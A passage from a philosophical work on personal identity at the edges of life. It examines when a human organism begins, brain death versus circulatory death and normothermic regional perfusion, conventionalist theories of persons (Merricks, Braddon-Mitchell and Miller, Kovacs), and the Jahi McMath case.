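In a 1999 draft of their paper, Smith and Brogaard rejected the idea that the presence of a human being could be "a matter of mere convention or fiat". They were right that the changes they describe are real. Cells start to exchange signals, a body axis forms and a baby begins to breathe, whatever anyone calls these events. Biology also rules out some answers, since a fetus does not change into a new kind of thing at viability and a new genome is not enough to make an organism.

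The remaining dates depend on what we require of an organism:

| Requirement | When a human organism begins |
|---|---|
| It is a living thing that can direct its own development | Fertilization |
| If it has many cells, they communicate and share out tasks | About days 4 to 6 |
| It has a body plan and can no longer split in two | About days 14 to 16 |
| It has a complete boundary and is not attached to another organism | Birth |

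Some of these requirements are better than others, because a definition of "organism" should also work for other living things. Flatworms are organisms even though they can split in two, so an inability to split shouldn't be required. Requiring a complete boundary also seems too strict, because conjoined twins don't each have one. These cases count against the last two rows, although someone could still choose gastrulation solely because it establishes the body plan.

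The first two rows are only a few days apart, but better microscopes would not necessarily show which is correct, because everyone already agrees that one cell becomes two inside the same shell. They disagree about how to describe this. Some say that a single organism used to have one cell and now has two. Others say that the zygote no longer exists and that the two new cells will not form an organism until they and their descendants start working together.

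If organisms can exist inside other organisms, an animalist can place Ruth's beginning within about the first 16 days. That is a much narrower range than the eight weeks McMahan allows for the start of a mind. But it applies to Ruth only if she is the organism, and embryology cannot show that she is.

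## Whether brain death or the end of circulation is the death of the person

Ruth's death, like her beginning, can be hard to date, even though she dies in a hospital with doctors watching. Doctors can declare a patient dead either because the whole brain has stopped working or because the heart and breathing have stopped, and on a ventilator the two can happen weeks or even years apart. Before hospitals had ventilators, the choice hardly arose, because a patient whose brain had died stopped breathing and the heart stopped within minutes.

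### From irreversible coma to a legal standard

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors count patients as dead once the whole brain had permanently stopped working. It called its report "A Definition of Irreversible Coma". McMahan, in *Brain Death*, takes the title as a sign that many people already equated permanently losing consciousness with dying.

McMahan (1995) recounts in *The Metaphysics of Brain Death* that the committee was open about its practical reasons. Hospitals were spending scarce resources on patients who would never wake up, while other patients died for lack of organs. If the first group were dead, doctors could turn off their ventilators without fear of prosecution, and surgeons could use their organs. These are reasons for wanting brain death to be death, but they don't show that it is.

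In 1981 a US presidential commission recommended a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which most American states have adopted in some form. Under the Act, someone is dead once they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Britain requires only the death of the brainstem, which at present soon leads to the death of the rest.

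Lizza (2018), in *In Defense of Brain Death*, points out that these two clauses are criteria for death, not a definition of it. The commission gave its definition separately. Doctors also need tests they can carry out at the bedside.

| Level | Brain death | Circulatory death |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: what death is | The body stops being an integrated whole | The same |
| Criterion: what condition is enough for it | Irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain | Irreversible loss of circulation and breathing |
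| Test: what a doctor checks | No response, no brainstem reflexes, no attempt to breathe when the ventilator pauses | No pulse or breathing for several minutes |

The tests for brain death may not match the legal criterion. Amir Halevy and Baruch Brody argued in 1993 that some patients who meet the tests keep certain brain functions. In some of them the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, still controls the release of a hormone that regulates the body's water. The Act requires the loss of *all* functions of the entire brain, so these patients do not meet its criterion. Yet the 2023 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology and three other medical societies allows doctors to declare them dead. The Uniform Law Commission, which is responsible for the Act, tried to revise it but paused in September 2023 because its drafting committee could not agree.

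Legislators could remove this mismatch by changing a few words. It is harder to decide whether the criterion fits the definition, because an organism might survive the loss of its entire brain.

### Whether the brain holds the organism together

The neurologist James Bernat and his colleagues Charles Culver and Bernard Gert gave the best-known defence of the brain-death criterion in 1981. They defined death as the "permanent cessation of functioning of the organism as a whole". An organism functions as a whole when its organs adjust to one another, as they do to keep body temperature steady. Bernat and his colleagues thought this coordination depends mainly on the brain. If they were right, a ventilator attached to a brain-dead patient keeps organs working after the organism has died.

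The organs should then fail soon after brain death, whatever doctors do. D. Alan Shewmon, a neurologist who had once defended brain death, searched more than 12,000 sources for exceptions. In a 1998 paper, he reported finding about 175 patients whose hearts had kept beating for at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death. He had enough detail to analyse 56 of them and estimated that about half would last two to three months, after allowing for cases in which someone had stopped the treatment. Younger patients lasted longer, and some went home on ventilators.

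The most extreme case was a boy known as TK, whose doctors diagnosed brain death when he was four. His body lasted another twenty years. Omelianchuk reports in *Brain Death as the End of a Human Organism* that a scan when TK was eighteen showed no blood flow inside his skull, and that the autopsy showed a shrunken, calcified sphere where his brain had been.

According to Shewmon, such bodies can eliminate waste, balance their energy and salts, heal wounds and fight infections, and children's bodies can grow in proportion and go through puberty. Some have sustained pregnancies. A 2010 review by Majid Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues found 30 reported cases of brain death in pregnant women, and 12 of the babies survived the first weeks of life. McMahan notes that the mothers' bodies redirected blood to the womb and adjusted their immune responses to the fetus. He finds it hard to believe that a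 dead organism could do this. On his account, the coordination is still internal but decentralized, because the organs respond to signals from one another.

Long survival after brain death is diagnosed is rare, partly because families and hospitals seldom continue treatment. But if an organism could not function as an integrated whole without a brain, there should be no such cases. TK's scan and autopsy make misdiagnosis very unlikely in his case. Bernat himself wrote in 2014 that integration is not the strongest justification for brain death, and that what matters is that the organism as a whole has ceased to exist, but he still needs a reason to think that it has.

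Shewmon also compared brain death with a high spinal cord injury, which cuts the brain off from most of the body. A conscious patient with such an injury may need a ventilator, and the brain no longer controls the organs below the injury through the cord. Everyone accepts that this patient is still a whole living organism. Shewmon reasoned that since the body is in much the same state after brain death, the brain-dead patient must also be an organism, though an unconscious one.

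Omelianchuk replies that the capacity for thought and action, rather than the bodily functions, may be what makes the conscious patient an organism. Omelianchuk also finds Shewmon's standard too broad. Shewmon counts something as an organism if it has at least one property that belongs to the whole and not just to its parts, and he once accepted that a conscious brain in a vat would qualify. The body left after the brain was removed could have most of the functions on Shewmon's list, so it would qualify too. Yet the brain and the body can't both be the original patient, for the same reason that an embryo can't be both of the twins it splits into.

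Shewmon answered that a real hospital bed contains only one piece of living matter. Omelianchuk thinks this misses the point, since something in the bed could be alive without being the patient. On this view, "living remains" might describe TK's body better than either "patient" or "corpse". The view is coherent, but the vat example supports it only weakly, because having two equally good candidates for being the patient gives us a reason to deny that either is, and after ordinary brain death there is only one candidate.

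Lizza uses headless bodies to try to avoid counting a living organism in addition to the person. Suppose that surgeons moved Ruth's head onto another body, where she woke up, and machines kept her headless body functioning. If someone then switched off the machines, nobody would have died. Lizza concludes that bodily functions are not enough for the life of a human being, whether or not a dead brain is attached. McMahan could agree that no *person* would die when the machines stopped, and still say that an organism did. The example relies on the assumption, which most people share, that Ruth goes where her head goes. Given that assumption, it helps to show that she would not be the brain-dead body, but it doesn't show that the body is biologically dead.

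### The work that an organism has to do

In 2008 another advisory body, the President's Council on Bioethics, gave up the claim that a brain-dead body lacks integration and defended the brain-death criterion on new grounds. It argued that an organism has "a needy mode of being". Unlike a stone, an animal must get oxygen and food from its surroundings to survive. The Council thought that this "fundamental work" requires an organism to be open to signals from the world, able to act to get what it needs, and able to sense the need that drives it to act.

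According to the Council, a patient has these capacities if she tries to breathe or shows any sign of consciousness, even if only by waking and sleeping. Ruth would therefore survive her first stroke, after which she breathes and opens her eyes but has no mental life. She would die when her whole brain failed. The ventilator would then push air into her lungs, but her body would make no effort to breathe.

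Michael Nair-Collins and Franklin Miller object that the choice of functions is arbitrary. The lungs' ability to pass oxygen into the blood is just as necessary for life as the effort to breathe, and it continues after brain death. Omelianchuk answers that causes can be equally necessary and still differ in where they come from. A car with a flat battery can run after a jump start, but that doesn't mean the battery is working. Similarly, a ventilator can replace the drive to breathe without restoring it.

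That explains what the patient has lost but not why losing it is death, since a machine can replace a vital function in someone who is plainly alive. McMahan describes a patient in a vegetative state who then suffers damage to the breathing centre in the brainstem. She has lost the drive to breathe, unlike a patient whose diaphragm is paralysed but whose brainstem still sends the signal to breathe. The table compares her with others who need or might need a ventilator.

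| Patient | Aware | Sometimes awake | Drive to breathe | Organs respond to one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious, with a high spinal injury | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vegetative state | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vegetative state, breathing centre destroyed | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brain death | No | No | No | Yes |

On the Council's account, the patient in the third row is alive only because she still wakes and sleeps. But she is aware of nothing when awake, so it is odd to say she senses a need or acts to satisfy it. McMahan thinks a little remaining brainstem activity is too small a difference to count her as alive and the brain-dead patient as dead.

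Miller and Robert Truog point out that a brain-dead body also fights infection and heals wounds, and other critics add that it takes in nutrition. Omelianchuk replies that all of these depend on breathing, which is how an organism actively takes in oxygen and gets rid of waste. They do depend on oxygen, but TK's body fought infections for years without any drive to obtain it.

### Three weeks old and without a brain

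Some writers have concluded that if a human life ends when the brain stops working, it ought to begin when the brain starts. In 1985 the physician John Goldenring put this start at about eight weeks and proposed that a human being begins then.

McMahan uses the example of an embryo three weeks after fertilization to argue that a human organism can be alive without brain activity. The embryo has no brain, but its cells have already specialized and work together, so it is clearly a living organism. McMahan infers that the death of a human organism can't consist in brain death.

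One could reply that an organism needs a living brain only once it has a brain. Plants live without one, and so may very young embryos. McMahan objects that, on this view, an organism whose brain had been surgically removed could be alive while an otherwise identical organism whose brain had died in place was dead.

A better version of the reply is that an organism can come to depend on an organ as it grows. An embryo also lives for a time without a beating heart, but nobody infers that an adult can live without circulation. The embryo's survival without a brain therefore shows that not every living human organism needs one, but leaves open whether an adult does. To find out, we have to look at adults and children whose brains have died, as Shewmon did.

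Embryos create more difficulty for the President's Council's view. Omelianchuk says that fundamental work can take different forms at different ages, and that an embryo dies when its cells lose the capacity to divide. But a three-week embryo absorbs what it needs without a nervous system to sense the need. A brain-dead body on a ventilator also absorbs oxygen and food. Someone who counts absorption as the embryo's own work has to explain why it doesn't count as the brain-dead body's own work.

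Symmetry between a person's beginning and end works better when both depend on the mind. If Ruth ends when her brain loses the capacity for consciousness, it is natural to say that she began when her brain acquired it. McMahan uses this symmetry to test theories of when a person ends. If Ruth ended only when the last activity anywhere in her brain stopped, then by symmetry she would have begun with the first activity anywhere in it, which he thinks would be an arbitrary place to put her beginning.

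### One death or two

McMahan concludes that people have wanted brain death to be a criterion for both the irreversible loss of consciousness and the death of the organism. Brain death falls between these events. Ruth's mind could end in the first stroke, while her brainstem still works, and the organism could stay alive on a ventilator after her whole brain had died. McMahan therefore holds that the person and the organism die separate deaths. The person dies by ceasing to exist, and the organism dies when its parts irreversibly stop working together.

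On this view, whether Ruth still exists depends on which part of her brain the stroke destroyed. Consciousness depends on a system in the brainstem that works rather like an on-off switch. If the stroke destroyed only this switch, McMahan thinks Ruth would still exist, since the parts of her brain that produce thoughts and feelings would be intact. She would never wake up, because no doctor can repair the switch, but a repair is possible in principle. If the stroke destroyed the cerebrum instead, even a perfect replacement would not bring her back. Two patients could therefore be equally unresponsive even though the person still exists in only one of them.

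Culver and Gert objected that death is a biological concept, so only an organism can literally die. They said that "the death of a person" means the death of the organism that was the person. McMahan replies that ordinary language has both this biological concept of death and a concept of death as ceasing to exist. A preacher who promises that believers will never die means that they will never cease to exist, not that their bodies will keep functioning. And when an amoeba divides in two, it ceases to exist without dying in the biological sense. These examples answer the objection about language, but they don't show that anything in Ruth's bed has ceased to exist.

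Another objection to counting two deaths is that one is simpler. Omelianchuk thinks a patient in a vegetative state is a single organism with a terrible injury, and that we don't need a second thing that has already ceased to exist. McMahan can point out that families often say such a patient "is not there anymore". But he admits they may mean only that nothing can matter to her now, which is also a possible reading of Nancy Cruzan's gravestone. This objection is only as strong as the case for animalism, because someone who already thinks Ruth is not an organism has to allow that she and the organism could end at different times.

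Brain scans have found signs of awareness in some patients whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative. A hospital that treated the loss of consciousness as death could therefore declare a conscious patient dead. McMahan accepts that this risk may justify using brain death in law for now, because brain death leaves the least doubt that the person has gone.

### "Irreversible" and "permanent"

Doctors declare most deaths by checking the heart and breathing. This seemingly uncontroversial part of the Act has become harder to defend as surgeons take more organs from people declared dead this way. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network counted 943 such donors in 2010, or 12 per cent of deceased donors, and 7,283 in 2024, or 43 per cent.

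Such a donor is usually a patient on life support whose family has agreed to stop it. When the heart stops, doctors wait, often for about five minutes, and then declare death. They wait to make sure the heart will not restart by itself, but they cannot wait long because the organs deteriorate without blood. In a study published in 2021, Sonny Dhanani and colleagues monitored 631 patients after the withdrawal of life support. Some hearts restarted, after pauses of up to four minutes and twenty seconds.

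Five minutes may be long enough to rule out a spontaneous restart, but often not a restart with chest compressions and electric shocks. The Act requires the loss of circulation to be *irreversible*, which ordinarily means that nothing could restore it. Many doctors say instead that the loss must be *permanent*, meaning that circulation will not return by itself and nobody will try to restore it.

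Suppose that Ruth and the woman in the next bed both have a cardiac arrest at noon. At five past, their hearts and brains are in exactly the same condition. Ruth has refused resuscitation, so her circulation has stopped permanently. A team is about to resuscitate her neighbour, so her neighbour's circulation has stopped only temporarily. If permanence is enough for death, Ruth is dead and her neighbour is alive, although they do not differ physically.

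McMahan gives a reason to reject this in a discussion of unconscious patients. He imagines a man who could wake up if someone roused him, but an explosion kills him before anyone does. It would be absurd to say that the man had been dead since his last experience, but would have been alive all along if someone had woken him. McMahan argues that whether a person is alive at a given time depends on their condition at that time, not on what anyone does later.

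Bernat defends "permanent" as a reliable stand-in for "irreversible". If nobody intervenes, a heart that has stopped for good soon can't be restarted, and the brain soon can't recover. So a doctor who declares death five minutes after the heart stops is at worst slightly early. Those few minutes make no difference to a family at the bedside, but they matter when a transplant surgeon is waiting, because the dead donor rule forbids surgeons to take vital organs from anyone still alive.

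### Restoring circulation after death

A newer procedure, normothermic regional perfusion, makes the idea of permanence even harder to defend. After doctors have declared a donor dead, surgeons block the arteries that supply the head and use a pump to send warm, oxygenated blood through the abdominal organs, and sometimes the chest, where the heart may beat again. This keeps the organs in better condition for transplant.

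Critics think that normothermic regional perfusion undoes the donor's death. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist, said in NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) that being dead by circulatory criteria means nobody will try to re-establish circulation, which is what the surgeons do. Kusterbeck reports that a working group of the American Society of Transplant Surgeons disagrees. The group issued 14 recommendations and considers the procedure consistent with ethical and legal ideas of death. The organizations that arrange donations stress in AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026) that the procedure starts only after the patient has died.

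Timing alone doesn't answer Ross's complaint, which is about what happens afterwards. A defender can say that circulation *to the brain* has stopped permanently, and that this is what counts. Canada's 2023 clinical guideline supports this approach by defining death as the permanent cessation of brain function, whether the cause is a brain injury or the end of circulation. But then the end of circulation counts as death only because it brings about the death of the brain, and Shewmon's evidence becomes relevant again. With the pump running, the donor's trunk is in much the same state as TK's body on a ventilator. An animalist who thinks that TK was alive has good reason to think that the pump keeps the donor alive too, or revives her.

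On McMahan's view, a person lasts as long as her capacity for consciousness, so the blocked arteries matter most. Five minutes after the heart stops, some donors' brains might still recover if blood returned. Such a donor still exists when the doctor declares her dead, and the surgeons' clamps keep the pump from saving her. Clamping the arteries might be permissible, since she was dying and nobody was going to treat her, but the declaration would still have come too early.

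OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) mentions verified reports of blood reaching the brain, which it describes as "extremely rare". This can happen if a clamp fails or blood takes an unusual route to the head. OPTN's president, John Magee, set out precautions in its *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*. Surgeons should cut the blocked arteries and let them drain, so that pressure can't build up and push blood into the brain. They must not use paralysing drugs, because these could hide an attempt to breathe. If the donor shows signs of life, the team must hand her back at once to the doctors who were caring for her.

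The last instruction treats someone who has been declared dead as a patient who may be alive. McMahan observes that when an apparently dead organism recovers, we tend to conclude that it wasn't dead after all. But it isn't always clear what counts as recovery. OPTN's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP) Workgroup* (2026) describes a June 2026 meeting where members debated whether movement of the diaphragm means that blood has reached the brain or could be a spinal cord reflex. They agreed that the surgical team should pause and leave the judgement to the patient's own doctors.

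OPTN's board approved the first national policy on the procedure on 6 November 2026, and it takes effect on 6 December. NPR reports that surgeons must cut openings in the blood vessels to the head as well as clamp them, and that the policy recommends against paralysing drugs. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon who was the first to report signs of life to the federal agency in charge, doubts the policy adds much protection, and critics say most surgeons already do both. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at the agency, says the procedure is safe if surgeons do it properly. The policy makes it less likely that a donor's brain will recover, but it doesn't settle whether a donor with a beating heart and no blood flow to the brain is dead.

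### Whether there is a moment of death

It may be a mistake to look for a single moment of death. Halevy and Brody proposed that no such moment exists and that death is a process in which functions stop at different times. They thought doctors should ask separately when each action is permissible. On their proposal, hospitals may stop treatment when the patient has permanently lost consciousness, surgeons may take organs when the patient meets the usual tests for brain death, and undertakers may begin their work when the heart has stopped.

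Under this scheme, nobody has to say whether Ruth is dead on the ventilator to know what to do. But each rule needs its own moral defence. Surgeons could no longer justify taking organs just by saying that the donor is dead, and would have to argue that it is acceptable to take them from someone at that stage of dying.

Bernat replies that the proposal confuses death with the dying that precedes it and the decay that follows it. He argues that since a dying patient is still alive and a decaying corpse is already dead, death must be the event that separates the two. This doesn't follow, because the change could be gradual. Bernat needs the further claim that every organism is always either alive or dead. McMahan doubts this for someone whom doctors have frozen and could revive. He thinks that once we know the condition of the frozen body, there is no further fact about whether it is alive,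 and we should say whatever best fits our beliefs about clear cases.

Winston Chiong reached a similar conclusion about brain death in 2005. He argued that no definition of death fits all the cases, because "alive" is a vague word that we apply based on many features that usually occur together, such as breathing, responding and resisting decay. When some of these features are gone and others remain, as after brain death, there may be no definite answer about whether the word applies. Chiong thought we could still accept brain death as a way of making the concept more exact. Legislators who adopted it would be drawing a line through the unclear cases for practical reasons, and another country could draw the line elsewhere without making a biological mistake.

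## Whether a convention or a law could make or end a person

Merricks thinks nobody's existence depends on a convention of any kind, and he asks who among us "honestly fears death by paradigm shift." If he is right, Ruth can't exist under one country's law and not under another's, even if the two countries can draw the line of death in different places without either making a biological mistake.

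### Merricks's argument

A realist can admit that conventions sometimes cause deaths. In Merricks's example, a queen shouts "Off with his head!" and, because of the customs of the palace, the man is beheaded with an axe. A conventionalist needs a closer connection, in which a change of convention would itself *be* someone's ceasing to exist, rather than leading to it through a physical event such as a beheading.

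Merricks argues that no version of conventionalism can supply this connection:

1. Either convention only selects which of several existing things is the person, or it does something more.
2. If it only selects, each of those things begins, lasts and ends independently of convention. Realism is then true of all of them, including the one that is selected.
3. If it does more, then Ruth's persisting from Monday to Friday consists partly in conventions.
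4. That is possible only if her existing at a given time consists partly in conventions.
5. In that case a fully developed, conscious human organism is not enough for one of us to exist, because the conventions might be missing.
6. But such an organism is enough.
7. So convention does nothing more than select, and realism is true.

A conventionalist might object to the second step on the grounds that selection still leaves several equally good ways to describe what happens to us. Merricks answers that the best description is the most complete one, which lists every candidate and how long each lasts. Once we have that list, there is nothing left for us to settle by convention about what exists.

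The sixth step is the most important, and it doesn't assume that you are an organism. Baker and Parfit could both accept that wherever there is a conscious adult human organism, there is somebody. Merricks considers the objection that we also need other things, such as oxygen, to exist. He replies that the organism's existence must already guarantee anything else we need, and it doesn't guarantee conventions about persons. A human organism could exist for an hour without any such conventions. Someone might answer that organisms are products of convention too. But then our evolutionary ancestors should be too, and many of them lived before there were any conventions.

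However, this step covers only conscious, fully developed organisms, so it leaves out the ten-week fetus and the patient after the stroke. Someone could accept it and still hold that convention matters when consciousness is absent. On this view, Ruth exists while she is awake, whatever anyone thinks, but whether she still exists after the stroke depends partly on how people treat the patient. Merricks would say that this still makes her a product of convention, but that doesn't follow, because consciousness might be enough for her existence at one time and suitable practices at another. The view is strange, since the same woman's existence would depend first on her own brain and later on other people's habits. But Merricks's argument does not rule it out, so the argument is weaker for the beginning and end of life than for the middle.

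### Whether people had to exist before their conventions

Merricks also finds conventionalism viciously circular, although his case against it doesn't depend on this. Only people can have conventions. If people exist only where there are conventions, the first people would have needed conventions before there was anyone to have them. Nations don't have this problem, because the people who create them are not nations.

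In *How to be a Conventional Person*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reply that the earliest practices didn't require persons. Apes plausibly have some regard for their own futures, and squirrels store nuts for the winter. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller call such habits "proto-conventions" and the creatures that have them "proto-persons". As brains, societies and languages became more complex, proto-conventions gradually became conventions and proto-persons became persons.

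*Conventionalism about Persons and Reflexive Reference* revives the objection with an example adapted from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a tree in a swamp and, by pure coincidence, produces a being exactly like an ordinary human. Suppose no creature with attitudes of any kind, not even an ape or a squirrel, has existed before. This "Swampman" could apparently think straight away.

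Braddon-Mitchell and Miller can answer that the practices they care about most are dispositions inside the being itself, so Swampman would arrive already disposed to plan and to worry about his future. They must then distinguish the human being who has these dispositions from the person the dispositions help to make. This distinction removes the circularity, but it lets a conscious human being with plans and worries exist independently of any convention, and Merricks can ask why that human being isn't one of us.

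### What the replies cost

Kovacs accepts the first half of Merricks's argument, that how long a thing lasts never depends on anyone's mind. He says that only the reference of "I" is up to us. By Merricks's definition this makes him a realist, which he can admit without giving up much of his view. But his concession means that Ruth can't make anything last longer by changing her beliefs.

The drawback is that many things share Ruth's chair and think her thoughts, and Kovacs allows that more than one of them may be a person. Olson has asked what we owe these others. Suppose Ruth spends a dull afternoon on her tax return so that she can enjoy the refund next year. Some of the thinkers in her chair exist only for that afternoon, so they do all the work but never get to enjoy the refund. Kovacs takes this problem seriously but hasn't solved it.

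Kovacs's view also has an odd result about memory. A traveller enters a teletransporter sure that she will die, and the woman who steps out is sure that she survived. Kovacs says that both are right, because "I" referred to one thing before the trip and to another afterwards. But if the woman adds, "I used to think I wouldn't survive," she is mistaken, because the earlier thought was about something else.

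Braddon-Mitchell and Miller instead deny that a conscious human organism is enough for one of us to exist. Merricks speaks of "an entity like you or me", and they ask how it must be like us. A conscious human organism must be a primate like us, but it might lack the plans and self-concern that they require of a person. Merricks could reply that a *fully functioning* human would have plans. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller would agree that such a human is enough, but only because this description includes the practices.

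Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also consider what would happen if a law declared that people with brown hair were not persons. At first, the brown-haired would still be persons. Other people might slowly stop praising and blaming them. Much later, and probably only after "massive intervention", the brown-haired might lose all concern for their pasts and futures. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller say that the brown-haired would then no longer be persons. So on their view a law cannot end a person directly, but it might start a process that eventually does.

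But these human beings would still feel hunger and pain. If a woman's persecutors destroyed all her interest in her own future and then went on hurting her, it would be hard to believe that she had escaped them. If Braddon-Mitchell and Miller mean only that she has stopped being a *person*, an animalist can agree, because "person" may name a phase. If they mean that she no longer exists, they have to explain why the human being in pain is somebody else. The fact that this human being is unlike us in some respects doesn't explain it, since people can change enormously and still exist.

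### Whose attitudes count at the edges of life

Fetuses have no attitudes about themselves, newborns have hardly any, and a patient in a coma cannot form any. If attitudes help settle when we begin and end, then in these cases they must be someone else's, or the individual's own from another time.

Kovacs thinks that the question whether we were once fetuses has no general answer, because it depends on each individual's own attitudes at a later time. If Ruth believes at forty that she began in the womb, her "I" refers to something that was once a fetus, while if her brother believes that he began at birth, his "I" refers to something that never was. Both can be right, even if they developed in exactly the same way. Kovacs denies that Ruth's beliefs at forty change what happened before she was born. Something that was once a fetus and something that wasn't already exist, and her beliefs settle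 only which of them she calls "I".

A fetus that dies never has any later beliefs, so Kovacs relies here on how other people talk. He suggests that "this toddler" refers to something that will normally outlast toddlerhood, because nearly everyone uses the phrase that way. "This fetus" may not refer to anything definite, because people disagree about whether fetuses grow into adults or are replaced by them. He says that public usage may also settle what a name refers to when we give it to a newborn who will never develop a first-person perspective. His theory therefore depends on public usage, rather than the individual's own beliefs, in just those cases where doctors and courts can't ask the individual.

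Braddon-Mitchell and Miller require the practices to be present at the time in question. Dispositions count, so Ruth is still a person when she is asleep. They call it controversial whether fetuses and brain-dead patients are persons, but say that if these individuals are not, it is because they aren't inclined to project themselves into the future. A newborn would seem to fail this test too. Her parents' plans for her don't change this, because Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think social practices matter only through their effects on the individual's own practices.

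The table applies these theories to five cases. The middle column shows what would follow if a community's attitudes alone selected the person.

| Case | Kovacs: her own beliefs select | The community's attitudes select | Braddon-Mitchell and Miller: her own practices help to make her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetus who grows up | Depends on what she later believes | Depends on the community | Not yet a person |
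| Fetus who dies | Public usage, which may settle nothing | Depends on the community | Never a person |
| Newborn who grows up | Depends on what she later believes | Depends on the community | Apparently not yet a person |
| Reversible coma | Depends on her beliefs before and after | Depends on the community | A person if she keeps the dispositions |
| Permanent unconsciousness | Depends on her earlier beliefs | Depends on the community | No longer a person |

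The last row has an uncomfortable result for Kovacs. Of two women with the same injury, one could still exist because she had always thought of herself as an organism, while the other could have ceased to exist because she had thought of herself as a mind. The result is easier to accept, but also less interesting, given that he believes an organism is present and a mind has ended in both cases, so the women differ only in which of these each used to call "I".

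Longenecker, in *Community-Made Selves*, argues that other people have a say even in the case of a healthy adult. Seika moves to a town where everyone assumes that teletransportation kills the traveller. She believes she would survive a trip, but signs a year's lease without telling her landlord so. Three months later she teletransports, and the landlord gives the apartment to a new tenant. Longenecker thinks the landlord is entitled to do this, and therefore that "Seika" on the lease did not refer to what she had in mind. If neither of them had any reason to know what the other believed, Longenecker thinks nothing would settle what the name referred to.

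When two people discover such a difference, he says, they have to negotiate, as an American and a Briton might on discovering that one of them says "I had tea" after eating only a muffin. Neither can settle the matter alone, even when the disputed word is "I".

The lease is good evidence about how to read contracts, but not about whether a person has survived. Landlords and tenants need to rely on what each could reasonably take the other to mean, so the landlord might be within his rights even if the whole town was wrong about teletransportation and the person at his door really was Seika.

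Infants and comatose patients can't negotiate. Ruth could do so in advance, by writing in her directive that "I" stands for something that ends when she permanently loses consciousness. If her doctors accept this, they know whom the document is about. A newborn depends entirely on other people, which helps her if they welcome her, but some communities have treated certain infants as though they didn't matter. If convention only selects what the word "person" refers to, their neglect changes the word's reference, and the baby still exists. If a community's practices help to make persons, their neglect would prevent a person from existing, so the community would have wronged nobody. This is a strong reason to reject a public version of strong conventionalism.

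### Choosing one's own conventions

Suppose that Ruth, soon after her diagnosis, thinks of the patient in late dementia as someone else. A therapist offers her a course that would lead her to look forward to the patient's good days and dread the bad ones as her own. She has savings, which she could spend on a long trip now or on better care for the patient.

On a realist view, the course can change how Ruth feels about the future but not how long she will exist. But if her attitudes help determine whether she survives, the therapy might give her extra years, though it is hard to say who would gain them. Braddon-Mitchell and West give all her perspectives equal weight, and on their view taking the course would make "I" ambiguous between two overlapping people. *Animal Interrupted* describes the resulting problem as a kind of circle, because Ruth needs to know who she is to choose rationally,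 but who she is depends on what she chooses.

Miller offers two solutions in *Prudence and Person-stages*. The first is to give less weight to the interests of someone who is not definitely oneself. Miller suggests a weight of one half as a possibility, by analogy with an even chance of surviving, but doesn't insist on it. Suppose that the trip is worth 1,000 units of well-being to Ruth and the care is worth 1,500 to the patient:

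- Care: 1,500 × ½ = 750
- Trip: 1,000 × 1 = 1,000

On these figures, Ruth should take the trip. If the care were worth 3,000 units, it would count for 1,500, and she should save the money.

This gives her a way to decide, but it no longer treats all the stages of a life equally, and that equal treatment was what led to the problem. The comparison with an even chance is also doubtful because Ruth has nothing further to find out, as Bernard Williams noted about borderline survival.

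Miller's other solution, "prudential relativism", is that each stage of a life should judge by its own conventions. Before the therapy, Ruth has no self-interested reason to save for the patient, but afterwards she can rightly complain that she was imprudent not to have saved. Each judgement is correct by the standards in place when she makes it, and there is no neutral standpoint from which to ask what she ought to have done.

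*Animal Interrupted* objects that this doesn't help the person who has to decide. Ruth could already see what each perspective recommended, but she wanted to know which to adopt. Miller could answer that Ruth already has a perspective and can only decide from that perspective. This is a good answer for someone whose attitudes are settled. But people who wonder whether to change how they think of their future are often already torn between perspectives, and relativism gives them no single set of standards to apply.

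Kovacs's theory makes the choice much less important. On his view, the therapy would change what Ruth called "I", but not how long anything in her chair lasted. She could still have good reasons to save for the patient, including the reasons anyone has to look after a helpless old woman.

### Two death certificates

In 2013 an Ohio judge told Donald Miller, who was standing in front of him, that he was still legally dead. A court had declared Miller dead in 1994, eight years after he disappeared, and state law allowed only three years to reverse such a ruling. Nobody concluded that Miller did not exist. His case is easy because everyone agreed about the facts and about what it takes to be alive. People disagreed about both in the case of Jahi McMath.

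Jahi McMath was thirteen when she had throat surgery at a hospital in Oakland, California, in December 2013. She bled heavily afterwards, and her heart stopped. Doctors restarted it but declared her brain-dead three days after the operation. A court-appointed specialist agreed, and the county issued a death certificate. Her family believed she was alive, and in January 2014 they moved her to New Jersey on a ventilator.

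New Jersey forbids doctors to declare someone dead by brain criteria if they have reason to believe that this would violate the patient's religious beliefs. In those cases, they must wait until the heart and breathing have stopped for good. Hospitals there treated Jahi McMath as a living patient after doctors in California had declared her brain-dead. She went through puberty, and she died in June 2018. New Jersey issued its own death certificate, so she has two, dated four and a half years apart.

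If the law determined whether she existed, she would have ceased to exist in California and begun to exist again when she reached New Jersey. Even a conventionalist has no reason to say this. Her mother talked to her and made plans for her in both states, and crossing a border changed nothing in her brain or attitudes. It did change what hospitals owed her and who would pay for her care, but these legal and financial matters are not among the practices that Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think most important.

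New Jersey's rule resembles private conventionalism in that a doctor could declare one of two patients with identical scans dead but not the other, because the two had held different beliefs. But the statute restricts when doctors may *declare* death. A state can do this out of respect for religion, as some states let families refuse an autopsy, without implying that a patient's beliefs keep her alive.

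The disagreement was also partly about her medical condition. Shewmon studied videos in which she seemed to move when her mother asked her to, and concluded that she no longer met the criteria for brain death. Other neurologists were not persuaded. If Shewmon was right, California's death certificate didn't describe her later condition even by the state's own standard. The question mattered financially because California capped some damages for a patient who had died of malpractice, while a living patient could claim the cost of future care. In 2017 a California judge allowed the family to continue arguing in court that she was alive.

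Neither a realist nor someone who thinks that convention selects among candidates has to say that her existence depended on which state she was in. The realist can say that one or both certificates had the wrong date. The other can say that each state recorded a real event, the end of brain function in one case and of circulation in the other.

### Laws about the beginning

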